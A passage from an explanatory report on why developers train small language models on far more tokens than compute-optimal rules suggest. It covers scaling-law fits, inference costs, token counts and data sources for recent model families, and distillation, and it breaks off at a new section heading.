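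The formula itself may also have the wrong shape for overtrained models. It treats the effects of size and data as separate, so that doubling the text lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this on more than 500 runs and found it not quite true. The formula worked well in the middle of the range but was off by several percent where size and text were most out of proportion. At a loss of 2.27, an error of 2 percent would be 0.045, twice the model's remaining distance from its floor. Videau and colleagues got better predictions by raising the sum of the two terms to a power, which lets size and data interact.

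Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, fitted a formula of this kind to runs with up to 1,600 tokens per parameter, counting repeated text. They were mainly interested in a modified architecture, but they fitted ordinary models as well. For these, with unrepeated text, the formula is

L = 0.5 + [(1.75/n^0.112)^3.75 + (1.40/d^0.126)^3.75]^(1/3.75)

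with n in hundreds of millions of parameters and d in tens of billions of tokens. Because of the high power, the larger of the two terms determines most of the loss, so whichever of size and data is in shorter supply is what limits the model. Simply adding the terms made the errors about three times larger.

Repeating the example for 0.6 billion parameters with each set of constants shows which conclusions depend on the formula.

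| Constants from | Loss at 12 billion tokens | Loss at 36 trillion tokens | Lowest possible loss | Compute-optimal model with the same loss | Extra compute for the small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 2.67 | 2.18 | 2.12 | 4.2 billion parameters, 161 billion tokens | 32 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.67 | 2.27 | 2.24 | 3.5 billion parameters, 75 billion tokens | 81 times |
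| Huang and colleagues | 2.19 | 1.94 | 1.93 | 2.6 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | about 200 times |

(The losses in the last row are not comparable with the others, because the text was different. The parameter count in that row also leaves out the tables that turn tokens into numbers.)

The first two rows come from the same experiments. They agree almost perfectly at 12 billion tokens, where there was data, but differ by 0.09 at 36 trillion, which is beyond the range of the experiments. The original constants are known to be a poor fit, so the lower two rows deserve more weight. For the model with 8 billion parameters, the formula from Huang and colleagues gives about 12 times the optimal compute instead of 5.5.

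The figure of 81 is therefore accurate to within a factor of a few at best. In all three versions, however, the small model ends up very close to its floor, and a model four to seven times larger could have reached the same loss with a few percent of the compute or less.

### The critical model size

In 2023, machine learning researcher Harm de Vries examined how much smaller a developer can make a compute-optimal model and still reach the same loss by training it for longer.

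Shrinking the model raises the size term, so extra text has to lower the data term by the same amount to keep the loss unchanged. This takes relatively little text at first, but the data term cannot fall below zero. Once the size term alone equals the loss above E, no amount of text is enough. With the refitted constants, this happens at 14.6 percent of the compute-optimal size.

| Size, compared with the compute-optimal model | Tokens needed for the same loss | Compute needed |
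|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 1.26 times |
| 30% | 8.7 times | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 18 times | 4.5 times |
| 20% | 70 times | 14 times |
| 17.5% | 300 times | 53 times |
| 14.6% or less | impossible | impossible |

These multiples are the same for every compute budget. The blog Educating Silicon published a similar table soon after the refit, with slightly higher figures at the small end (15 times the compute at 20 percent and 66 times at 17.5 percent). Tiny differences in the constants have large effects close to the limit.

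De Vries used the term "critical model size" for the point where further shrinking stops being practical, and put it at around 30 percent of the compute-optimal size. With the original constants, a model that small needed about twice the optimal compute. De Vries meant this as a region of diminishing returns, not a sharp boundary. The refit makes the curve steeper, so returns diminish sooner.

Both models in the example are past this point. The 8-billion-parameter model is 24 percent of the size of its compute-optimal equivalent, where the extra compute is still moderate. The 0.6-billion-parameter model is at 17 percent, where the curve is almost vertical, so its extra compute is 81 times rather than 5.5 times.

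The limit also applies to a language model with 750 million parameters, as many as the genome has bytes. By the refitted formula, such a model could never match a compute-optimal model with more than about 5 billion parameters, however long it trained. Cotra's formula has no such limit because it doesn't include loss. If the 21 billion data points it gives for the smaller model were ordinary tokens, that model's loss would be about 2.56. More text could lower the loss by at most 0.35, to a floor of 2.21.

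## Why developers train small models past the compute-optimal point

Compute-optimal training minimizes the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward, which is called inference. Inference takes only the forward pass, or about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token the model reads or writes. Training happens once, while inference continues for as long as people use the model. A model with 7 billion parameters needs slightly more than half as much compute per token as one with 13 billion, regardless of how much compute went into training each.

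For a popular model, inference can use more energy than training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites Google's report that inference accounted for 60 percent of its machine learning energy use between 2019 and 2021, and Meta's 2022 report of 65 percent for its language model.

Meta's developers overtrained the first Llama models because, as Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) wrote in *LLaMA*, the preferred model for a given level of performance is "not the fastest to train but the fastest at inference". They trained their smallest model, with 6.7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens, or about 150 per parameter.

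### Minimizing training and inference together

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far this reasoning should go. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues fixed the loss and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its lifetime:

total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × S

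N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the number of tokens the model will process in use, counting prompts and answers. The loss formula gives the combinations of N and D that reach the chosen loss, and a computer search finds the one that needs the least total compute.

For example, a developer might plan a compute-optimal model with 13 billion parameters and expect it to process 2 trillion tokens after deployment. A model with 7 billion parameters can reach the same loss if it trains on about twice as much text as the larger model.

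| | 13 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 577 billion | 1.24 trillion |
| Training compute | 4.5 × 10²² FLOP | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| Inference compute | 5.2 × 10²² FLOP | 2.8 × 10²² FLOP |
| Total | 9.7 × 10²² FLOP | 8.0 × 10²² FLOP |

The smaller model saves 17 percent of the total compute. Its additional training takes about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, which the developer recovers after the model has processed roughly 600 billion tokens in use.

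The condition for the best balance is similar to the one for compute-optimal training. Making the model 1 percent larger now raises the cost of both training and inference by 1 percent, while adding 1 percent more text raises only the cost of training. At the optimum,

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β × (1 + S/(3D))

If the model will process far fewer tokens in use than in training, the last factor is close to 1 and the usual rule applies. If it will process three times as many in use as in training, the factor is 2, and the size term should be twice as large relative to the data term as in a compute-optimal model, so the developer should train a smaller model on more text. Sardana and colleagues consider a compute-optimal model with 30 billion parameters that will process 10 trillion tokens in use. They recommend replacing it with a model of 13.6 billion parameters trained on 2.84 times as much text,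 which reduces total compute by 28 percent.

Solving the condition for S gives the amount of use that would justify a training run. With the refitted constants from 2024, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes the least total compute to reach its loss if it will process about 190 trillion tokens in use. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, the figure is about 1.8 quadrillion, or 1.8 million tokens for each of a billion people. The two models start to save compute over their compute-optimal equivalents much earlier, after about 11 trillion and 22 trillion tokens respectively, but at that level of use a somewhat larger model trained on less text would save more. These figures are rough because they depend on extrapolating the loss formula, but they suggest that saving FLOP is not the only reason for training the smallest models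 on so much text.

### The cost in money

Counting FLOP understates the cost of inference. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the parameters from memory again, while most of its arithmetic units sit idle. Sardana and colleagues note that chips typically reach 40 to 60 percent of their peak speed in training, but may reach only about 1 percent when generating text. Reading a prompt is much more efficient, because the model can process all of the prompt's tokens at once.

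They therefore repeated the calculation in dollars, using rental prices for Nvidia's A100 chips. They assumed that the chips run at 50 percent of peak speed when training and reading prompts and at 1 percent when generating text, and that each request has 70 tokens of prompt and 215 tokens of answer. The table shows the best replacement for the 13-billion-parameter model for handling 3.5 billion requests, or about a trillion tokens.

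| | Lowest total FLOP | Lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8.3 billion | 4.3 billion |
| Training tokens | 967 billion | 3.1 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | about 120 | about 720 |
| Saving | 8.5 percent | 49 percent |

The same demand thus justifies six times as many tokens per parameter when the developer counts money instead of FLOP. Much of the difference comes from the 1 percent figure, which applies when a chip handles few requests at a time. A company with many users can fetch the parameters once and use them for many answers, so its generation costs are lower and its most economical model is larger.

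Both versions of the method require the developer to know the demand before training starts. Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, consider this impractical. They also note that parameter count is an imperfect guide to speed. A model computes its layers one after another, so a deep, narrow model is slower than a shallow, wide one of the same size. They found speed differences of up to 3.5 times between models with equal parameter counts.

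### Experiments with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter

The calculation is useful only if small models keep improving at such high ratios. Sardana and colleagues tested this by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, without repeating any text. The loss kept falling at every ratio they tried, and so did the error on a broad set of tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

Only the smallest model, with 150 million parameters, was trained on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. The next largest was trained on up to 1,000 tokens per parameter, and the model with 750 million parameters, the same as the number of bytes in the human genome, was trained on up to 500.

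Sardana and colleagues reported no evidence for de Vries's critical model size. However, a loss that keeps falling doesn't rule out such a limit, because the loss may still be approaching the floor set by the model's size.

The savings may be smaller than the method predicts. When the formula was fitted only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much the longer runs would gain from extra text, so a small model may need more training than predicted to match a larger one. None of the paper's fitted curves matched the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model well.

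### Training a model that gets many attempts

Sardana and colleagues assumed that a model answers each request once. Developers can also let it try a problem many times, which changes the calculation because a smaller model can make more attempts for the same compute. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) accounts for repeated attempts in its Train-to-Test scaling laws.

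They measured success by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

One attempt costs about 2N FLOP per token, so a model with an inference budget of C can make

k = C/(2N)

attempts. Halving the number of parameters doubles the number of attempts. The developer then has to choose a size and a number of training tokens that give the best result for a fixed training budget and a fixed inference budget.

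Roberts and colleagues predicted the result in two ways. In one, they added a term G/k^γ to the loss formula, so that the loss on a task falls with more attempts as well as with more parameters and more text. In the other, they predicted pass@k itself, which requires estimating how much the questions differ in difficulty. For example, if a model always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong, its average success rate is 50 percent. Putting that average into the pass@k formula would give 99.9 percent after ten attempts, but the real figure would still be 50 percent. They therefore used a distribution of success rates across questions, whose shape depends on the model's loss.

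They fitted both versions to 106 checkpoints, or saved models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters and roughly 50 million to 120 billion training tokens. Of these, 85 came from an earlier study of compute-optimal training, and Roberts and colleagues trained the other 21 at higher ratios of tokens to parameters. To test the predictions, they fitted the laws to the 85 older models alone and compared the forecasts with the results of the overtrained models. The relative error was 2.8 percent for the version based on loss and 8.4 percent for the version based on accuracy. Both forecasts were somewhat too optimistic, but under both laws the recommended ratio is far above 20 tokens per parameter.

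Roberts and colleagues also compared models directly, giving each 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP for inference. Within these budgets, a model with 37 million parameters can train on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter, and make 27 attempts at each question, while a model with 455 million parameters can train on close to 20 tokens per parameter and make about two attempts.

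| Task | Best overtrained model | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple arithmetic reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 1.2% (37 million) | 0.22% (611 million) |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

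The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks in the study, including the three that the table leaves out, but they may not give better answers on a single attempt. If all LAMBADA questions were equally hard, a success rate of 2.5 percent per attempt would be enough to reach 49.9 percent in 27 attempts.

The overtrained models kept their advantage when Roberts and colleagues fine-tuned the models on three of the tasks. On SciQ, for example, the best overtrained model scored 56.1 percent and the compute-optimal one 29.0 percent. The best ratio of tokens to parameters was somewhat lower than before fine-tuning, which is consistent with earlier evidence that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune.

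All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, and Roberts and colleagues chose tasks easy enough for models of that size. Some scores are still so close to zero that doubling them means little in practice. The recommendations for larger budgets, up to 10²⁵ FLOP, are extrapolated from training runs that used less than a hundred-thousandth of that compute.

A bigger limitation is that pass@k counts a question as solved if any attempt is correct. This makes sense for programs that must pass a set of tests or proofs that software can check. For most other questions, someone still has to pick out the correct answer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues write that the gains from more attempts tend to level off when the system takes a majority vote or lets another model choose, whereas the failure rate keeps falling with a perfect checker. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on models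 that act on their own, likewise says the gains depend on the task and the method of checking. Without a good checker, the case for a very small model with many attempts is much weaker than the table suggests.

### Memory, speed and battery life

On a phone, limited memory may leave the developer no choice about the model's size. Developers usually compress each parameter to four bits, or half a byte, so a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 GB. *MobileMoE* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an app can use roughly 5 GB of memory on current smartphones. The model also needs memory for the text it has already processed. *MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports that models with a billion parameters or more quickly ran out of memory on a Samsung Galaxy S22 when processing passages of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

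Phones used to have less memory. The iPhone 13 had 4 GB, while the iPhone 17 has 12 GB. *MobileLLM* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2024) argued that an app should take no more than a tenth of a phone's memory, because it shares that memory with the operating system and other apps. On phones of the time, with 6 to 12 GB, this left room for a model with about a billion parameters or fewer.

Battery life is another reason to use smaller models on phones. At 0.1 joules per token for every billion parameters, a model with 7 billion parameters generating 10 tokens per second would drain a fully charged iPhone in about two hours of conversation. A model with 350 million parameters could run for more than a day at the same rate.

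Smaller models also run faster. On the Galaxy S22, the number of tokens per second was roughly inversely proportional to model size. *Less Is More* (2026) describes building a word game that runs a language model on the phone. The model generated 30 to 35 tokens per second, so a puzzle of 150 to 200 tokens took five to seven seconds. The developer had listed larger models as candidates but dropped them without testing them, partly because each download would have taken 10 to 30 minutes.

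A recent model from Alibaba shows how such limits can determine the number of tokens per parameter. According to the *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026), the developers wanted a model that would use less than 300 MB of memory and generate at least 200 tokens per second. They tried sizes from about 50 million to 1.3 billion parameters on an iPad, and the largest that met both requirements had about 300 million. They then trained a model of that size on 4.1 trillion tokens, which is about 13,700 tokens per parameter, or almost 700 times the compute-optimal ratio. The training took around ten weeks on 32 chips.

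Memory is becoming a less strict limit on the total number of parameters. *Millie 2* (Krause, 2026) describes a model with 177 billion parameters that runs on an iPhone with 12 GB of memory. Most of the parameters stay in the phone's storage until they are needed, and the model uses only about 6.7 billion of them for each token. It generates 14 tokens per second, far below Alibaba's target, and its compressed parameters take up 56 GB. A small model is still the practical choice for apps that need quick answers or have to share the phone with other software.

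### Choosing the size first

Bian and colleagues argue that many developers choose a model's size to fit the device's memory and its training text from what is available, so the training compute follows from those two choices. In their version of the problem, the developer minimizes loss within limits on model size, training text and response time, with no limit on training compute.

Meta trained the Llama 3 models of 2024, which range from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on about the same 15 trillion tokens. This was close to compute-optimal for the largest model, but it gave the smallest almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. Meta (2024) estimated that the compute-optimal amount for the smallest model was about 200 billion tokens, but found that it was still improving at 15 trillion. Meta acknowledged that a larger model could have matched it with less training compute, but said it preferred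 the smaller one because it is more efficient at inference. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) adds that the overtrained models perform better than compute-optimal ones with the same inference budget.

A company that is already training a very large model also needs few additional resources to train a small one. Meta had collected the text anyway, and training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 2 percent of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it used to train the largest.

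Cotra's genome anchor has no variable for how many people will use the model or what device it will run on. This is reasonable because the anchor was meant to estimate the minimum training compute for a transformative model. Developers of small models, however, choose token counts that depend heavily on expected use. The table shows this for a model with 750 million parameters, using the optimum condition and the refitted constants. In each row, a model of this size reaches the resulting loss with the least compute for training and use combined.

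| Tokens the model will process in use | Best number of training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 billion | 23 |
| 270 billion | 100 billion | 130 |
| 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 1,300 |
| 280 trillion | 10 trillion | 13,000 |

The best amount of training for a model with 750 million parameters varies by a factor of almost 600. A developer who trains one on 10 trillion tokens may expect many people to use it, so the size of the training set is not evidence that the model needs that much data to learn.

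## How many tokens small models have been trained on, and where the text came from

The smallest model in a family is often trained on the same text as the largest, as with Llama 3. An early example is BLOOM, a family of multilingual models that an international research project released in 2022. The survey *Small Language Models* (2024) lists 350 billion tokens for both the 560-million-parameter and 1.1-billion-parameter versions, which is 31 times the compute-optimal amount for the smaller one. In 2025, Alibaba trained a model of almost the same size as that smaller version on 36 trillion tokens.

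### Token counts from 2022 to 2026

| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the 20 to 1 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 2022 | 0.56 billion | 0.35 trillion | 625 | 31 |
| Llama 1 7B | 2023 | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 150 | 7.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 290 | 14 |
| Gemma 2B | 2024 | 2 billion | 3 trillion | 1,500 | 75 |
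| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 94 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 2024 | 0.5 billion | 12 trillion | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2024 | 2 billion | 2 trillion | 1,000 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2024 | 0.49 billion | 18 trillion | 37,000 | 1,800 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2024 | 1.23 billion | up to 9 trillion | 7,300 | 370 |
| SmolLM2-135M | 2025 | 0.135 billion | 2 trillion | 15,000 | 740 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 2025 | 1.7 billion | 11 trillion | 6,500 | 320 |
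| Gemma 3 1B | 2025 | 1 billion | 2 trillion | 2,000 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 4 trillion | 1,000 | 50 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2025 | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 21,000 | 1,100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 9,000 | 450 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 4,500 | 225 |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 | 190 |
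| LFM2.5-1.2B | 2026 | 1.17 billion | 28 trillion | 24,000 | 1,200 |
| LFM2.5-350M | 2026 | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | 80,000 | 4,000 |
| LFM2.5-230M | 2026 | 0.23 billion | 19 trillion | 83,000 | 4,100 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2026 | 2.69 billion | 34 trillion | 13,000 | 630 |

Most of these token counts come from the developers' own reports and model cards, but a few are secondhand. *Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, by Willison, gives 2 trillion for Llama 2, whereas Meta's later *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 1.8 trillion. The count for Llama 3.2 comes from *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025), and the one for the smallest SmolLM2 from *L20-Edu-135M* (2026). The Qwen2.5 row is based on the assumption that the smallest model was trained on the whole dataset, which *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) puts at 18 trillion tokens.

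Alibaba's Qwen models show the growth most clearly. The first were trained on 2 to 3 trillion tokens, according to *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), another survey. Alibaba raised this to 7 trillion for most of the Qwen2 models, then to 18 trillion and later 36 trillion, all within about two years.

Liquid AI, which makes models for phones, laptops and other devices, has used the most training tokens relative to model size. *Introducing LFM2.5* describes extending the training of a model with 1.2 billion parameters from 10 to 28 trillion tokens. *LFM2.5-350M* describes the same change for a model less than a third as large. The even smaller model in *LFM2.5-230M* has the highest ratio of tokens to parameters in the table, and it has fewer than a third as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

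Google DeepMind trained the first 2-billion-parameter model in Gemma, its family of small open models, on 3 trillion tokens, according to *Gemma* (2024). It used only 2 trillion for the next model of that size, described in *Gemma 2* (2024), and for the 1-billion-parameter model in *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, was trained on 14 trillion. The two later small models were trained to match the predictions of larger models, which makes their token counts hard to compare with those of other small models.

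### Comparing the figures

Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, which is 94 times the usual ratio of 20. The Decoder's *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"* and Willison both give a multiple of 75, because they compare the 15 trillion tokens with the 200 billion that Meta considered optimal for a model of this size. All of these figures are correct, but readers can easily mistake 1,875 for a multiple of the recommended amount, which would overstate the overtraining by a factor of 20.

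The factor of 100 to 1,000 in The Decoder's headline is a guess by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, about how far most models at the time were from the point where more training would stop helping.

What counts as a token also differs slightly between rows. Meta gave Llama 3 a larger vocabulary than Llama 2, so the same text takes up to 15 percent fewer tokens. Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens could therefore hold as much text as 17.6 trillion Llama 2 tokens. For the larger Gemma 3 models, some of the tokens represent images.

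Developers also count parameters differently. Gemma 3 1B uses 302 million of its parameters for the tables that turn tokens into numbers. Leaving them out would raise its ratio from 2,000 tokens per parameter to almost 2,900. The choice matters more for models that use only some of their parameters at a time. AI Productivity's *Liquid AI Releases 8B MoE Model Trained on 38 Trillion Tokens* describes one with 8 billion parameters that uses 1 billion for each token. Its ratio is 4,750 tokens per parameter counting all its parameters, or 38,000 counting only those used for each token. This eightfold difference is still small compared with the range in the table, where the highest ratio is about 550 times the lowest.

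Some of the newest models have no published token count. In *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind lists the number of parameters and chips, the types of data and a cutoff date of January 2025, but no longer gives the number of tokens. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters in early 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026). The overview on Qwen's model card for the 4-billion-parameter version includes details such as the number of layers and the vocabulary size, but not the amount of training text.

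### Qwen3's three stages

*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training every model, from the smallest to the largest, on a total of 36 trillion tokens in three stages, rather than in one long pass through a single collection.

The first stage used more than 30 trillion tokens in 119 languages, in passages of 4,096 tokens. It was meant to teach the models language and general knowledge.

The second stage used about 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text. Alibaba increased the share of science, engineering, mathematics, code, reasoning and synthetic text (text written by other models). It also lowered the learning rate faster during this stage. Developers often save their best text for the period when the rate is falling.

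The third stage used hundreds of billions of tokens from long documents and raised the maximum length of text the models could handle from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Three quarters of the text was in passages of 16,384 to 32,768 tokens, and the rest was in shorter ones. This stage was a tiny part of the total, but it alone gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model more than ten times the 12 billion tokens that would have been compute-optimal for its entire training.

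An experiment at Meta suggests that the text used near the end of training can greatly affect a small model's performance. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that ending training with practice questions from two mathematics tests raised the performance of the model with 8 billion parameters by 24 percent on grade school problems and by 6.4 percent on competition problems. The model with 405 billion parameters hardly improved. Because the practice questions came from the same tests, these gains probably overstate the improvement in the small model's general mathematical ability. Meta left such questions out of the data for the released models.

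Other developers divide the training differently. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives the figures for two models:

| | SmolLM3 | Olmo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8 trillion tokens | 5.93 trillion tokens |
| Later stages, including long documents | 3.2 trillion tokens | 0.15 trillion tokens |
| Share of the later stages | 29 percent | 2.5 percent |

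The figure for Qwen3 is roughly 15 percent. SmolLM3 was then trained on another 37.5 billion tokens of instructions and answers, about 0.3 percent of its earlier total. Including this final training would hardly change the token counts in the main table.

SmolLM3 comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. In *SmolLM2* (2025), the company's researchers describe how they trained its previous model. After each stage of training, they checked the model's performance and adjusted the proportions of web text, mathematics, code and instructions by hand for the next stage. They built new datasets where they found the existing ones too small or too low in quality. They report that the 1.7-billion-parameter model outperformed Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Alibaba trained on a larger dataset.

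### Filtered web pages

Nearly all of the text for the first Llama models came from the web. Touvron and colleagues took 82 percent of it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, including the part they took from C4, an already filtered version of the archive. Code, Wikipedia and books each made up 4.5 percent, and scientific papers and a question-and-answer site made up the rest.

The best-known sources of good text are small. The proportions of training data and numbers of passes that Touvron and colleagues report imply that Wikipedia in 20 languages came to about 26 billion tokens and their two book collections to about 28 billion. Either would have been enough to train a 0.6-billion-parameter model compute-optimally, but together they would make up only 0.15 percent of the tokens Alibaba used for Qwen3.

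The web is far larger. RedPajama v2, a public dataset from 2023, has 30 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text in five languages, according to *Multilingual Large Language Models*. But much of the web consists of menus, advertisements, error messages and copies of other pages.

To prepare web text for Llama 3, Meta wrote a program to extract the main text from web pages while preserving mathematics and code. Meta kept only the latest version of each page and removed near-duplicate documents. It also removed any line that appeared more than six times in a batch of 30 million documents. This deleted some good text along with menus and cookie warnings, but models trained on the result did better in tests.

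To judge the quality of the remaining documents, the researchers described what they wanted to Llama 2 and had it assess a sample. Running Llama 2 on the entire web would have taken too much compute, so they trained a much smaller model to imitate its judgments and score the documents. They built similar filters to find pages with mathematics, reasoning and code. They then reduced the share of subjects that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. The final mixture was about 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent code and 8 percent text in other languages.

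A developer can get more text by filtering less strictly. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba relaxed its quality threshold and increased its dataset from 7 to 12 trillion tokens. A model trained on the larger set was not significantly better, so Alibaba saved compute by training its larger models on the 7 trillion tokens. It used all 12 trillion for the smallest model, which needs little compute per token.

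The ratio of 24,000 tokens per parameter for Qwen2-0.5B therefore includes 5 trillion tokens that had made little difference in Alibaba's own test.

### Text from PDFs and from other models

For Qwen3, Alibaba doubled its dataset again, partly by adding text from PDFs and similar documents. It fine-tuned a model that can read images to extract the text, then used a second model to clean up the results. This produced trillions of additional tokens. The method is valuable because many books, papers and reports exist mainly as PDFs, which ordinary web scraping handles badly.

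Alibaba also had three of its earlier models write trillions of tokens of new text. One was a general model, one specialized in mathematics and one in code. They produced textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and pieces of code in dozens of fields. Alibaba also added more text in other languages, raising the number of languages from 29 in Qwen2.5 to 119 in Qwen3.

To choose the training text, Alibaba's developers labeled more than 30 trillion tokens by subject, educational value and safety, then trained small models on different selections to see which worked best. The labels let them select individual documents, whereas previous methods had mostly set proportions for entire sources, such as books or code.

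Synthetic text makes a token count harder to interpret. A textbook written by Qwen2.5 reflects what that model learned from its own 18 trillion tokens, and may be easier to learn from than the original web pages. A small model trained on it benefits from the larger model's training as well as its own. Alibaba describes the amount of synthetic text only as "trillions" of tokens, so it is unclear how much of the 36 trillion is synthetic.

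### Repeated text

A training total can also count the same text more than once. Touvron and colleagues trained their larger Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens, which included 2.45 passes through Wikipedia and 2.23 through the books, but only about one through most of the web text. The smallest Llama model was trained on 1 trillion tokens in the same proportions, or about 1.75 passes through Wikipedia and 1.6 through the books. Repeating a small, good source lets a developer make it a larger share of the training data.

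Repeating the training text a few times seems to do little harm. In Thomas's small experiment, training on the same text twice worked almost exactly as well as training once on twice as much text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale, with hundreds of training runs. They found that up to four passes through the same text were almost as good as the same amount of new text. Further passes helped less and less, until they had almost no effect.

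If this result holds for today's small models, a developer could get most of the benefit of 36 trillion tokens from 9 trillion unique tokens. That is a large extrapolation, because the study's runs used at most about 900 billion tokens. Overfitting seems unlikely, since these datasets are hundreds of times larger than the minimum that Kaplan and colleagues' formula gives for a model with 750 million parameters.

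For some models there is no way to tell how much of the text was new. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge* lists Liquid AI's training data as undisclosed. Liquid AI's model card for *LFM2.5-1.2B-Base* gives a training budget of 28 trillion tokens and a knowledge cutoff of mid-2024. The additional 18 trillion tokens could be new web pages, synthetic text, further passes through the original 10 trillion, or a mix of these.

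### Small models that learn from larger ones

Some small models learn directly from a larger one, usually through a method called distillation, so their own token counts understate what they learned from. In ordinary training, the text supplies one correct answer for each prediction, such as "tea" after "She poured herself a cup of". In distillation, a larger model called the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next token in the same passage, perhaps 45 percent to "tea" and 40 percent to "coffee". The small model learns to match these probabilities, which contain more information than the one word that came next.

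Google DeepMind trained all the Gemma 3 models by distillation. For each token of text, it sampled 256 possible tokens according to the teacher model's probabilities and trained the small model to match the teacher's probabilities for those tokens. It had already used distillation for the Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) identifies the teacher for those two models as the 27-billion-parameter model, which had been trained on 13 trillion tokens. The 2 trillion tokens listed for Gemma 2 2B do not include those 13 trillion. Distillation may be one reason Google DeepMind could use far fewer tokens per parameter than Alibaba or Liquid AI.

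Other developers start by pruning a larger model, which means removing some of its parts and training the rest to work without them. The small model then starts with much of what the larger one learned, instead of with random parameters. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) describes how Mistral AI made its Ministral 3 models, with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, by repeatedly pruning and distilling a model with 24 billion. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B in a similar way from the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. A pruned model's token count covers only the training after pruning.

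After training the Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens, Alibaba used the large ones to train the small ones to reason and answer questions. It found that this distillation worked better than reinforcement learning and took less compute. On a smaller scale, Liquid AI used its 350-million-parameter model to help fine-tune its 230-million-parameter model, and for *LFM2.5-2.6B* it first trained separate teacher models for different subjects. In these cases, the main token count is still a fair measure of the first and longest part of training, apart from any synthetic text it includes.

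The genome anchor's formula estimates how much data a model needs without a teacher. Gemma 3 1B had a teacher, so its 2 trillion training tokens can't be compared directly with the formula's 21 billion data points. A full count would also include the teacher's training data and the compute used to train the teacher and run it on all 2 trillion tokens.

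## What the extra tokens buy and where the gains stop

Most published experiments on overtraining stop at a few thousand tokens per parameter, far below the 60,000 that Alibaba used for its smallest Qwen3 model. Within the range those experiments cover, a model's loss usually keeps falling, and researchers can predict by how much. The known problems mostly appear in models much smaller than the genome anchor's, or when a developer fine-tunes the model or compresses it for a phone.

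### Predicting overtrained models from cheap ones

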